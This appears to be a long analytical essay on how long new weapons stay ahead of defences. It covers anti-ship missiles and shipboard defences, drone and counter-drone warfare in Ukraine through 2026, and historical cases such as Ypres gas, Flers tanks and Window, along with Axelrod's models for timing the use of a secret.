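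Allied fighters probably did more than jamming to protect ships. The historian Martin Bollinger, whose figures appear in The Week's *The Nazi smart bomb that inspired China's most dangerous weapon*, counts at most 51 hits or damaging near misses from about 470 missiles that responded to guidance. He considers fighter cover by far the most important reason for this low rate. Fighters forced the Germans to attack at dusk or at night, when they aimed less accurately, and the Germans lost bombers on about 15 percent of sorties.

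The first jamming that could have worked came 91 days after the loss of the Egret, although Allied crews had already learned to hide their ships with smoke. If the weapon's advantage ended when the convoys received their jamming escorts, it lasted seven or eight months.

### The Eilat and Israel's decoys

The Soviet Styx missile used its own radar to home in on a ship, so the crew that launched it could leave immediately after firing. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said. The destroyer's crew never fired its guns. Three missiles hit, and the ship sank with the loss of 47 men. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, writes that Israeli intelligence knew about the missiles at Port Said but had not told the captain.

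Israel began buying missile boats in 1962, after Egypt and Syria obtained Soviet ones, and CIMSEC's *The Impact of Insignificance* reports that the programme sped up sharply after 1967. The Israeli boats' Gabriel missile had a range of about 12 nautical miles, compared with 25 for the Soviet Styx, so Israeli crews would be under fire for 20 to 30 minutes before they could shoot back.

Herut Tsemach, a naval electronics officer, had to design a defence without a captured Styx to examine. Rabinovich recounts in *Navy* that Tsemach tried to imagine what his Soviet counterpart would have built. His system measured the wavelength and pulse rate of the missile's radar, then sent back similar pulses to drown out the real echo or create false ones. The boats also fired rockets filled with chaff, strips of aluminium that worked like the Window dropped over Hamburg.

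The first test in battle took place off the Syrian port of Latakia on the night of 6 October 1973. The Syrians fired eight Styx missiles, and all missed. The Israelis then closed in and destroyed three missile boats and two other vessels. By Schulte's count, Egypt and Syria fired 47 Styx missiles at Israeli vessels during the war without a hit, while Rabinovich puts the number fired at 54.

The small size of the Israeli boats may have helped protect them. In 1970 the Egyptians fired four Styx missiles at a fishing boat and none hit, though a near miss sank it. But size alone is unlikely to explain the complete failure of the Styx missiles against the Israeli boats, since 19 of the 50 Gabriel missiles the Israelis fired at enemy vessels hit, and many of those vessels were also small.

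Israel's ships were exposed for at most six years. The period may have been shorter, because the date of the battle shows when the system first faced real missiles, not when the navy finished installing it. Pakistan was still exposed in December 1971, when Indian boats fired seven Styx missiles at Karachi and its approaches. Six hit targets, and the Indians sank a destroyer and a minesweeper.

### Automatic guns for larger navies

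The US Navy had started work on a point defence before the Eilat sank. It adapted an air-to-air missile, the Sparrow, for ships and first tested the system at sea in February 1967. A sailor had to aim the missile's guiding radar beam by hand. After the sinking, the navy also ordered an automatic gun, Phalanx. It chose an existing six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon for Phalanx because, according to Naval Gazing, it needed the weapon urgently.

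Even so, the Phalanx prototype went to sea in 1973 and full trials took place in 1977, according to NavWeaps. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* says production began in 1978 and the aircraft carrier Coral Sea received the first installation in 1980. That July, a U.S. Naval Institute article (1980) was still urging the navy and its allies to give every ship a close-in defence. Support ships began receiving Phalanx in 1984.

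Phalanx can find a target, determine whether it is a threat and open fire without human help. One radar searches, and another tracks both the missile and the stream of bullets. The computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it, making corrections that no earlier gun crew could have made in the few seconds available.

Israel's problem was simpler because it had one known missile to deceive and only fourteen missile boats in 1973, whereas the Americans had far more ships to protect and wanted a weapon that would destroy many kinds of missile. Missiles also improved while the US Navy was installing its defences. GAO's *Comprehensive Strategy Needed to Improve Ship Cruise Missile Defense* (2000) cites a 1998 navy assessment in which only 12 of 150 ships had gained, or were due to gain, equipment that measurably improved their defence. Aircraft carriers and frigates rated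 low even against the missiles then in service. The auditors thought the ratings were too generous because they assumed perfect weather and equipment that never broke down. However, the ratings covered only each ship's ability to defend itself, and a carrier normally has escorts.

Automatic guns and better decoys probably gave the larger navies an adequate defence against missiles like the Styx during the 1980s, but newer missiles that flew lower or faster exposed many ships again. The larger navies' period of vulnerability therefore has no single end date.

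### How many shots a ship gets

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar at 25 metres and a missile at 4 metres, this distance is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or 28.8 kilometres.

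A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 96 seconds. Suppose the crew needs 20 seconds to detect it, confirm that it is hostile and launch an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second. By then the missile is 22.8 kilometres away, and the two meet 25 seconds later, 15.2 kilometres from the ship. If the interceptor misses and the crew takes 10 seconds to check each result and fire again, it has time for two more attempts.

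| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Delay before first launch | Where interceptors meet the missile | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 96 seconds | 20 seconds | 15.2, 8.1 and 3.4 km | 3 |
| 300 metres a second | 96 seconds | 80 seconds | 3.2 km | 1 |
| 700 metres a second | 41 seconds | 20 seconds | 6.8 km | 1 |

A crew that takes a minute longer to react loses as many attempts to shoot down a missile as it would if the missile flew more than twice as fast. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, about 3 percent of missiles get through when the crew has three attempts, and 30 percent when it has one.

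The Phalanx gun is the ship's last chance to shoot down a missile. Its bullets are effective to about 1,500 metres, a distance the slower missile covers in five seconds. At its original rate of 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun fires 250 rounds in that time.

Several missiles arriving together are much harder to stop. Ousborne notes in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* that many ships can guide only a few interceptors at once. A ship that can guide one at a time and gets three attempts would have to divide them among all the missiles in the salvo.

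### Missing defences and unused ones

Schulte collected 25 incidents from 1967 to 1992 and sorted the targets by whether they had defences and used them. Missiles hit 91 percent of the time against ships with no defence, 68 percent against ships that had one but did not use it, and 26 percent against ships that did use it. Crews who used their defences probably also had more warning, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference. The 26 percent figure is also low largely because of the Israeli success of 1973. In Schulte's "post 1982" figures, missiles hit ships that used their defences 45 percent of the time.

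On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets, French sea-skimming missiles, and one hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. The ship had anti-aircraft missiles and chaff but no automatic gun. Its crew took no action against the missile, which Schulte attributes to limited room and a lack of warning. An automatic gun or an earlier warning might have helped. Three weeks later HMS Ambuscade launched chaff in time to divert two Exocets, but they went on to hit the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor, killing twelve people.

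In May 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate USS Stark for an Iranian ship and hit it with two Exocets, killing 37 sailors. The frigate had modern defences, but its Phalanx was on standby and its chaff launchers were not armed.

INS Hanit, an Israeli corvette, had even more protection when a Hezbollah missile hit it off Lebanon in July 2006. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists 64 Barak point-defence missiles, a Phalanx, decoys and jammers. Israeli officials said they had not known Hezbollah possessed the missile, so nobody had adjusted the ship's electronic devices to counter it. That could explain why the jammers didn't stop the missile, but Phalanx identifies targets by their speed and course, so it didn't need that information. The crew's readiness is therefore the more likely problem.

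The Russian cruiser Moskva, which Ukraine sank in April 2022 with missiles launched from the shore, is harder to classify. It carried long-range anti-aircraft missiles and automatic guns, but it is unclear whether they were working or whether the crew detected the incoming missiles. CSIS's *The Future of Seapower* counts six Russian surface ships destroyed by long-range missiles. Some were in port, where they relied partly on defences ashore.

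### The Red Sea since 2023

Ships' defences have done much better against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. After the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden in late 2023, American and European warships went to protect merchant ships there. The destroyer USS Carney shot down 14 drones on 16 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). A year later, two destroyers escorting merchant ships stopped four missiles and three drones without damage, as the Associated Press' *US Navy destroys Houthi missiles and drones targeting American ships* (2024) reports.

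The most detailed public tally dates from January 2025. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that American ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles since October 2023. They had fired nearly 400 munitions, including 120 SM-2 missiles at up to $2.5 million each, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. These figures do not give an interception rate, because not every engagement succeeds. The number of engagements also depends on what is counted. Janes reports 770 by a single carrier group in the nine months to July 2024, but that total includes non-kinetic engagements, which do not physically destroy the target.

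The US Navy has reported no Houthi hits on its warships, but on 30 January 2024 one missile got within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, about five seconds' flight in the example above, before Phalanx destroyed it. *Last line of defense*, from the gun's manufacturer, RTX, calls this the first engagement at sea for Phalanx, which had been in service for more than forty years.

Steven Wills cautioned in 2024, writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, that most Houthi missiles were old designs or home-built, and that the Houthis had not fired large salvos. The campaign is therefore good evidence that alert crews can stop a few missiles at a time, but much weaker evidence of how they would fare against a major navy. Readiness was a problem here too. Denmark had to withdraw a frigate because its combat systems did not work together properly.

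Protecting the warships also did not stop the attacks on shipping. The United States had been striking the Houthis in Yemen since January 2024, and on 15 March 2025 it began a larger bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider. US Central Command later reported that ballistic missile launches had fallen by 69 percent and drone attacks by 55 percent. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said in testimony reported by Janes that 52 days of strikes had led to a ceasefire between the Houthis and American forces.

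## Drones and counter-drone defences in Ukraine since 2022

American forces engaged about 400 Houthi drones and missiles in fifteen months. In October 2026 Russia launched that many long-range attack drones at Ukraine every two days, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Much larger numbers of small drones fly at the front, where both armies use them and defend against them. Nearly all figures for both kinds of drone come from the warring parties, usually Ukraine.

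### Jammers and frequencies at the front

In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian units used small commercial drones to watch Russian columns from 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, *Mapping the MilTech War*, 2026). First-person-view (FPV) attack drones appeared in early 2023. The pilot wears goggles showing the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into a vehicle or trench.

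Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 kilometres from his drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. A small jammer can therefore protect the area immediately around it. During 2023 both armies moved from truck-mounted jammers to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms.

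Pilots responded by changing frequency. Drawing on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other specialists, Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that most FPV drones used frequencies around 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023, but that by 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200. A jammer built to cover the 47 megahertz between the two old frequencies would have to spread the same power over about 19 times the bandwidth, and would reach less than a quarter as far. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control links that detect jamming and switch channels automatically. Defenders added jammers for the new frequencies, but Molloy finds that they still have too few to cover the whole frequency range along the front.

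### Optical fibre and image recognition

On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that some Russian drones were trailing optical fibre. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. According to Molloy, Ukrainians copied the idea a week later. One manufacturer told her his company had built such a drone in 2022 but could not afford the fibre.

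Russia sharply increased production of fibre-optic drones from November 2024. It makes some of its own fibre at a plant in Saransk, while Ukraine depends on Chinese cable, according to the newsletter ukrainesarmsmonitor. By January 2026 the drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres.

Defenders now had to hit the drone or cut the fibre. Soldiers took up shotguns, which worked well in the woods of Russia's Kursk region, where pilots had to fly slowly to keep the fibre from snagging. Ukrainian units also set up rotating barriers of barbed wire to break the fibres. Ukrainian firms combined microphones, cameras and infrared lamps into detectors that could spot a drone about a kilometre away, which is one minute's flight at 60 kilometres an hour.

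Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the effect of fibre-optic drones when they write that fibre made the contest between drones and jammers obsolete. The spool of fibre makes a drone heavier and slower, and most of its advantages disappear where there is no jamming. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a fibre-optic drone to destroy a jammer so that radio-controlled drones could follow, which would be pointless if jammers no longer worked.

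By 2025 attackers also had drones that could finish an attack without the pilot. A small computer with its own camera takes over for the last few hundred metres, where the jammer is strongest and hills or buildings often block the radio link. Simple versions track a patch of contrast in the camera image, and more advanced ones are trained to recognise types of vehicle. A jammer can still help if it cuts the link before the pilot has chosen a target. Otherwise defenders depend on physical measures such as steel cages on vehicles, dummy equipment and gunfire, many of which are older than the new guidance. They also ram the reconnaissance drones that find the targets.

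FPV drones gained an advantage over defences in early 2023 and still hold it nearly four years later. Kostiuk and colleagues report that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 percent in 2025. Their source is a Ukrainian drone commander, who may overstate the effect of drones, but Molloy gives a similar figure of about 80 percent.

### Microphones and gun teams against the Shahed

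Russia began systematic long-range drone attacks in September 2022 with the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which it later built itself as the Geran-2. This propeller-driven drone flies at up to 185 kilometres an hour and can reach targets hundreds of kilometres away. Russian planners sent it low, often along rivers, to avoid radar.

Ukraine at first relied on anti-aircraft missiles, which were too scarce and expensive to use against so many Shahed drones. In 2023 it introduced a network of thousands of microphones on towers and utility poles. Software picked out the sound of a drone's engine, and a command system sent teams with searchlights and heavy machine guns into its path. In the 1930s, sound had travelled too slowly for Britain's acoustic mirrors to give enough warning of aircraft. But a Shahed moves only about 750 metres in the time its noise takes to travel five kilometres, and one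 of the thousands of microphones is usually closer than five kilometres.

Ukraine also jammed the satellite signals that the drones used to navigate. In 2024 Russia fitted the drones with aerials that filtered out much of the jamming, and added radar-absorbing materials. It also began sending cheap foam decoys called Gerberas to draw fire. Ukraine combined its acoustic, thermal and radar data to track the drones and decide which to engage first.

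In early 2025 Ukraine seemed able to stop nearly all Russian drones. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* gives a rate of 96.58 percent for January, and the trade site Unmanned Airspace gives 98 percent for February. But Russia launched more than four times as many long-range drones in 2025 as the 13,300 it launched in 2024, and by October the rate had fallen as low as 80 percent. The largest attack, on 7 September, involved 823 drones and missiles. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that analyses Ukrainian air force reports, estimates that about 40 percent of October's drones were decoys. Decoys and armed drones count equally towards the interception rate, so it is only a rough guide to the damage.

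### How interceptor drones work

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that a pilot flies into another drone or detonates beside it. Kostiuk and colleagues date the first ones to 2023, when Ukrainian units rammed Russian reconnaissance drones. According to Molloy, a first-person-view (FPV) drone first destroyed a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. The models built to catch Shahed drones fly at over 200 kilometres an hour and as high as 7 kilometres.

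The hard part is finding the target at night, as it was for British fighters in 1940. One crew follows the attacker on radar while another flies the interceptor towards it until the attacker appears on the interceptor's camera. A pilot told Molloy that success depended on how well the two crews worked together, and that his brigade mostly needed better radar. In March 2026 Ukrainian pilots made the first confirmed interceptions by remote operation, which lets a pilot work from another city instead of being stationed wherever the next attack might come.

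Serial production of the Octopus, an interceptor drone, began in November 2025 after long delays, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. By February 2026, interceptors accounted for about a third of the drones brought down over Ukraine and, according to Just Security, 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv. Russia sent around 400 drones on each of four nights that month, and Ukraine stopped at least 89 percent of them each night, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

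### Faster drones from the summer of 2026

| Period | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5,444 | 84% | 884 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | 83% | about 755 |
| March 2026 | 6,463 | 90% | 630 |
| May 2026 | about 7,500 | 92–95% | about 375–600 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90% | about 570 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 87% | about 640 |
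| October 2026 (Shahed types only) | 6,473 | 75% | 1,614 |
| 22–28 November 2026 | over 1,900 | 83% | about 325 |

All these figures originally come from the Ukrainian armed forces or government. The October row seems to leave out decoys, so it probably makes the defence look worse than the other rows do.

Russia first used jet-powered drones on a large scale in late July 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The newer Geran-4 can reach 500 kilometres an hour. A machine gun with a range of one kilometre has up to 39 seconds to fire at a Geran-2 passing overhead, but only 14 seconds for a Geran-4. Interceptors built to catch the Geran-2 cannot overtake the Geran-4. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*,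 adds that the Geran-4 flies much higher than earlier models, and attributes July's fall in the interception rate mainly to the faster drones.

The October figures support this explanation. Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shaheds that month, only slightly below the spring rate for all drones, but 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had given lower figures on 28 September, 70 and 57 percent, but those were for large attacks. Two days later, the defenders stopped 146 of 174 jet Shaheds in one daytime raid, or 84 percent (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). One raid is weak evidence of a trend, but the weekly rate had reached 77 percent by late November. Even then, 255 jet Shaheds got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 other drones (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's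 jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

Ukraine had a year's warning of Russia's jet-powered drones. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, an engineer said their slow introduction had given his team time to build faster prototypes. Harasym and colleagues nevertheless accuse Ukraine's leaders of failing to anticipate the threat. Both may be right, since prototypes offer little protection until they are ordered in quantity. The first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August 2026, and at the end of September Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, still described mass production as the main problem.

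The window for the propeller-driven Shahed arguably closed around May 2026, after about 44 months. Russia was by then moving production to jet drones, which suggests it no longer expected enough from the older model. But hundreds still got through each month, so by a strict standard the window may never have closed. The window for jet drones was still open at the end of November 2026, 16 months after their first large-scale use and about five months after they began to clearly affect the interception rate in July 2026.

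### Does the cycle take weeks?

Many observers say that each side in Ukraine now counters the other's innovations within weeks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites two estimates of the cycle for developing new drones and defences. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, put it at between two weeks and three months, while the war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it was typically a few months and only sometimes a few weeks. Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major modification to a Ukrainian long-range drone, and one of her interviewees said that changes came weekly. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks, but that describes how long knowledge stays useful, not how long a defence takes to build.

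These are the judgements of experienced people, and nobody seems to have tested them by timing a large number of countermeasures from start to finish. In the few cases with usable dates, the times differ widely.

| What was timed | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Ukrainian copy of Russia's fibre-optic drone | 7 March 2024 | A week later | 1 week |
| First reported success of the Sting interceptor against a jet drone | Late July 2025 | November 2025 | About 4 months |
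| Russia's increase in fibre-optic drone production | March 2024 | November 2024 | About 8 months |
| Growth of interceptors to a third of all drones brought down | February 2024 | February 2026 | 2 years |

The claim is therefore believable for a software change or a first working device. It is wrong for deploying a defence across the country or along the front, which has taken many months in every case for which dates are available. Even the move to new radio frequencies went on from 2023 to 2025.

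### What direct contact speeds up

Ukrainian soldiers often deal directly with the people who make their equipment. A unit that starts losing drones to a new jammer can describe the problem to an engineer, try a modified drone and report back, without waiting for a ministry to write a requirement. The state agency Brave1 gives grants to small firms and introduces them to military buyers. More than 2,000 firms have approached it. Kostiuk and colleagues found that new tactics regularly appeared in individual units before formal procurement could respond. Of the five stages of delay, direct contact between soldiers and manufacturers shortens detection, understanding and design.

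It does much less for production. The Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could make, and manufacturers still depend on China for most magnets, motors and processors. Manufacturers also don't control every part of the defence. Restrictions on American satellite services in October 2026 showed how much Ukraine's drone defence relied on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

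When each unit works closely with its own workshop, good ideas can spread more slowly because units end up with different equipment. One brigade in Molloy's study was using 14 types of interceptor. Ukrainian firms have begun to standardise their designs, which makes mass production easier but limits how far they can adapt the designs to each unit's requests.

Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine's main lesson was to start training people early, because the training cannot be shortened. A workshop can replace a drone's radio in days, but the pilot and radar crew need longer to learn to find targets together at night.

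## Why attackers waste the surprise of a new weapon

An attacker with a new weapon can use it as soon as a few are ready or wait until there are enough for a decisive blow. Early use reveals the weapon to the defender when there are too few to do more than limited damage. Waiting risks a leak, and the war may turn or end before the weapon is used. Critics have accused Germany of wasting gas in 1915 and magnetic mines in 1939, and Britain of wasting tanks in 1916. Both countries also held back Window, the radar-reflecting foil, for more than a year, which left their own bombers without its protection.

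### When to spend a secret

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated new weapons, broken codes and double agents as the same kind of resource. Using one risks revealing it, so its owner has to judge whether the present occasion is important enough. He illustrated the choice with a dice game, and his figures fit one in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any roll to collect $3 for each point on the die. Stopping at the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21, to collect $18. The best rule is to stop at a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average. A player should therefore pass up poor occasions without waiting for the best one.

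*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) developed the idea into a formula for attacks on computers through flaws unknown to the victim. The resource is a means of exploiting such a flaw. The stakes, s, are what a successful attack would gain now. The resource's owner knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if used now, and persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if left unused. The owner chooses a threshold, T, and attacks only when the stakes reach it.

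Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given period, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for gains that come later. If the owner attacks, it gains G and keeps a resource worth wSV. If it waits, it keeps one worth wPV. The value of the resource, V, is therefore q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, which rearranges to:

V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, q is two-thirds and G is 4.5, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher V. The table compares this case with a very short-lived secret and a permanent one. Stealth is half of persistence in all three cases.

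| Threshold | Value if P = 0.1 | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 3.66 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An owner should use a secret at once if it will soon expire, and save a lasting one for more important occasions. High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can probably use the secret again. If the stakes are occasionally enormous, the owner should be more willing to wait. For example, if the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the lowest stake worth using the secret for in the middle case would rise from the third to the fourth.

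Axelrod and Iliev cite China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010 as an example of premature use. China stopped the exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then began investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had given up a lasting means of pressure for a small gain. That judgement looks weaker now, because China still dominated the supply in 2025 and restricted exports again with considerable effect.

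The model does not account for weapons still in production, whose numbers grow while the attacker waits. Suppose a weapon loses all its surprise at first use, and waiting one period would multiply the gain by g. Waiting is then better when wPg is greater than 1, where P is the chance that the secret survives the wait. If w is 0.9 and the gain doubles, P must be above 56 percent.

### Gas as an experiment

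The German high command expected little from its chlorine attack at Ypres. According to the German official history, translated in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007), Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted to find out whether gas worked. He had reason to doubt it, since shells filled with an irritant had failed in the cold on the Russian front in January 1915. On 13 April the high command decided to move its main effort to the east, and an attack at Ypres would help to hide the troop trains. The historian Stuart Robson writes that eleven divisions were leaving.

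The Fourth Army, which was to make the attack, asked for an extra division to exploit any success. Its chief of staff recalled in 1931 that Falkenhayn refused. He had few troops to spare, doubted the gas would work, and did not want a division standing idle for the weeks it might take the wind to change. The German archives held no record of this exchange, but the delays make the last reason believable. The army had first planned to release the gas in early March, in a different sector. Calm air prevented another attempt on 15 April. On 22 April the troops were ready to attack at 6.45 in the morning, but the wind was not suitable until late afternoon, and darkness soon limited their advance.

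Waiting with the gas cylinders already in the trenches was dangerous. Jones reports that shellfire hit some of them and the gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. The secret was also less likely to last once thousands of men in the front line knew it. The Belgian general staff warned the French a few days before the attack, but they apparently ignored it.

The German commanders had no agreed plan for what to do when the attack succeeded. On 23 April the Fourth Army ordered an advance towards Poperinghe, a town well behind the Allied line. The high command replied that the only aim was to cut off the Allied positions around Ypres. When the Germans released gas on 2 May against troops with simple masks, it had almost no effect.

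EBSCO's account of the battle calls this the waste of a golden opportunity. An extra division might well have taken Ypres, but a larger gas attack would not necessarily have broken the whole front. General von Schubert, who commanded a corps there, later argued that the gas had worked properly only once, north of the village of Pilkem, because uneven ground made its effects unpredictable along a wide front. The attack still gave Falkenhayn the cover he needed for the move east.

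### Forty-nine tanks at Flers

On 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme, the British army sent all the tanks it had into action near Flers. *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916* gives the number as 49 and quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that his "land battleships" had been "let off prematurely on a petty scale". Churchill had wanted to wait for about a thousand, according to Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*. The French government, whose army was preparing its own tanks, had sent two envoys to London to ask for a delay, according to Military Wiki's *Battle of Flers–Courcelette*.

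Ernest Swinton, who had worked out how to use tanks and trained the first crews, also came to see the decision as a grave mistake. Military Wiki says he warned the British commander, Douglas Haig, beforehand. But Cooper, in *Haig's War Diaries* (1935), writes that Swinton does not appear to have raised the matter, although he knew of the plan and saw Haig more than once that summer. Cooper was Haig's sympathetic biographer, so both versions are open to doubt.

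The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* describes Haig as confident in the tank and eager to use it, against the advice of staff officers who wanted to save it for a mass attack. Cooper offers two defences of Haig's decision. The first is that many people hoped in September 1916 that the Somme would decide the war before winter, and a new weapon might have made the difference. Waiting looks so attractive in hindsight because we know, as nobody did then, that the fighting would last another two years. The second is that a weapon's worth could be learned only in battle.

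The breakdowns support his second point. Spartacus Educational's *Tank Attacks* reports that 17 tanks failed before they reached their starting point. At the same rate, almost 350 of Churchill's thousand tanks would have failed before the attack began, and factories would have built the whole thousand without the lessons of Flers.

The early attack also gave away less of the surprise than the critics feared. History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* suggests that the tanks' poor performance misled the German high command into thinking them ineffective, which delayed its own tank programme. In November 1917, fourteen months after Flers, the British attacked at Cambrai with more than 400 tanks and surprised the Germans. The Germans had dug wider trenches by then, but the tanks carried bundles of brushwood to fill them. The British had too few reserves to hold the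 ground they gained, and lost much of it to a counter-attack ten days later.

### A magnetic mine in the mud

Germany began laying magnetic mines in the autumn of 1939, before it had a large stock. In November its aircraft started dropping them by parachute into British coastal waters. Most earlier naval mines exploded when a ship struck them, but the magnetic mine lay on the bottom in shallow water and exploded when a steel hull passing above it changed the earth's magnetic field there.

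On the night of 22 November 1939 a German magnetic mine landed on mudflats at Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames, where the falling tide uncovered it. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry and a small naval team dismantled it the next day. Britain had laid magnetic mines itself in 1918 and already suspected that the Germans were using them, but engineers could now measure how strong a field set this one off. They fitted ships with electric cables that cancelled much of the hull's magnetism. By the spring of 1940 minesweepers were also towing cables that set the mines off at a safe distance.

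Germany dropped the mines beside a tidal shore, where Britain was likely to capture one sooner or later. With a larger stock, Germany might have blocked several major ports during the months when Britain had no reliable way to sweep the mines. Instead it used a few hundred, which caused serious but bearable losses.

### Why both sides held back Window

The History Man at Large's *Window and the RAF* (2011) dates the British trials of Window to 1941 and says it was ready by early 1942. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* puts its development in 1942 and adds that the government feared Germany would use it against British radar. German engineers had tested the same idea under the name Düppel, and Germany's leaders kept it secret for a similar reason.

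This fear made sense because Window was hard to keep secret once used. Anyone who picked up a few strips in a field could measure them, work out what they were for and have a paper factory copy them. Neither government knew that the other already had the idea. Using Window would therefore have taught the enemy little, but it would have removed the enemy's reason for not using it too.

The War Cabinet agreed to the use of foil on 15 July 1943, according to the History Learning Site, nine days before the first Hamburg raid. By then Germany had sent most of its bombers to Russia and the Mediterranean, and Britain had newer radar that was harder to confuse with foil. Allied troops had already landed in Sicily, so German foil could no longer disrupt the landings. British bomber losses were also climbing. Across six bomber groups, the share of night sorties lost ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent in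 February 1943 and from 3.8 to 7.1 percent in June, according to the Government of Canada's official air force history.

The groups' losses averaged about 5 percent from April to June, compared with 1.5 percent on the first night of Window. At best, using Window that spring would have saved roughly 35 bombers, carrying some 240 men, in every thousand sorties. But the full saving would have lasted only until the Germans adapted. Losses in two raids on Berlin, on 31 August and 3 September, were 7.6 and 6.3 percent, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. Using Window earlier would mostly have brought its most effective month forward, to a time when Bomber Command had fewer aircraft to protect.

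The delay was reasonable in the spring of 1942, when German bombers were still raiding English cities, but it is much harder to justify by the spring of 1943. When the Germans dropped foil over England that autumn, they had too few bombers to gain much from it.

### Sorting the causes

| Cause | Ypres, 1915 | Flers, 1916 | Window, 1942–1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the weapon | Strong, up to Falkenhayn | Common among senior officers, but not Haig | Little |
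| Need for a combat test | The main purpose | A benefit, perhaps not a motive | Small, since trials at home gave clear results |
| Pressure of events | Troops leaving for the east | Hope of victory before winter | Rising losses, which ended the delay |
| Fear of imitation | Little, because Germany thought the Allies lacked the chemical industry | A French worry more than a British one | The main reason for waiting |
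| No plan to exploit success | Yes | No, Haig had cavalry ready | No |

The magnetic mines fit this scheme less well. Germany believed in them and had tested them, so it most likely wasted their surprise because it was under pressure to hurt British trade early in the war.

Commanders who doubt a new weapon also tend to have no plan for exploiting it. They will not hold a division in reserve, and without that division even a striking success cannot be followed up. Fear that the enemy will copy the weapon, by contrast, grows with confidence in it.

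### Was early use reasonable?

Armed forces can defend using a weapon early by arguing that untested weapons often fail and that secrets leak anyway. Both claims are true of the cases here. Germany's first gas shells had no useful effect, and a third of the first tanks broke down. Britain recovered German beam receivers before the main German raids, and lost an aircraft carrying its own GEE navigation system seven months before the first large raid that used it.

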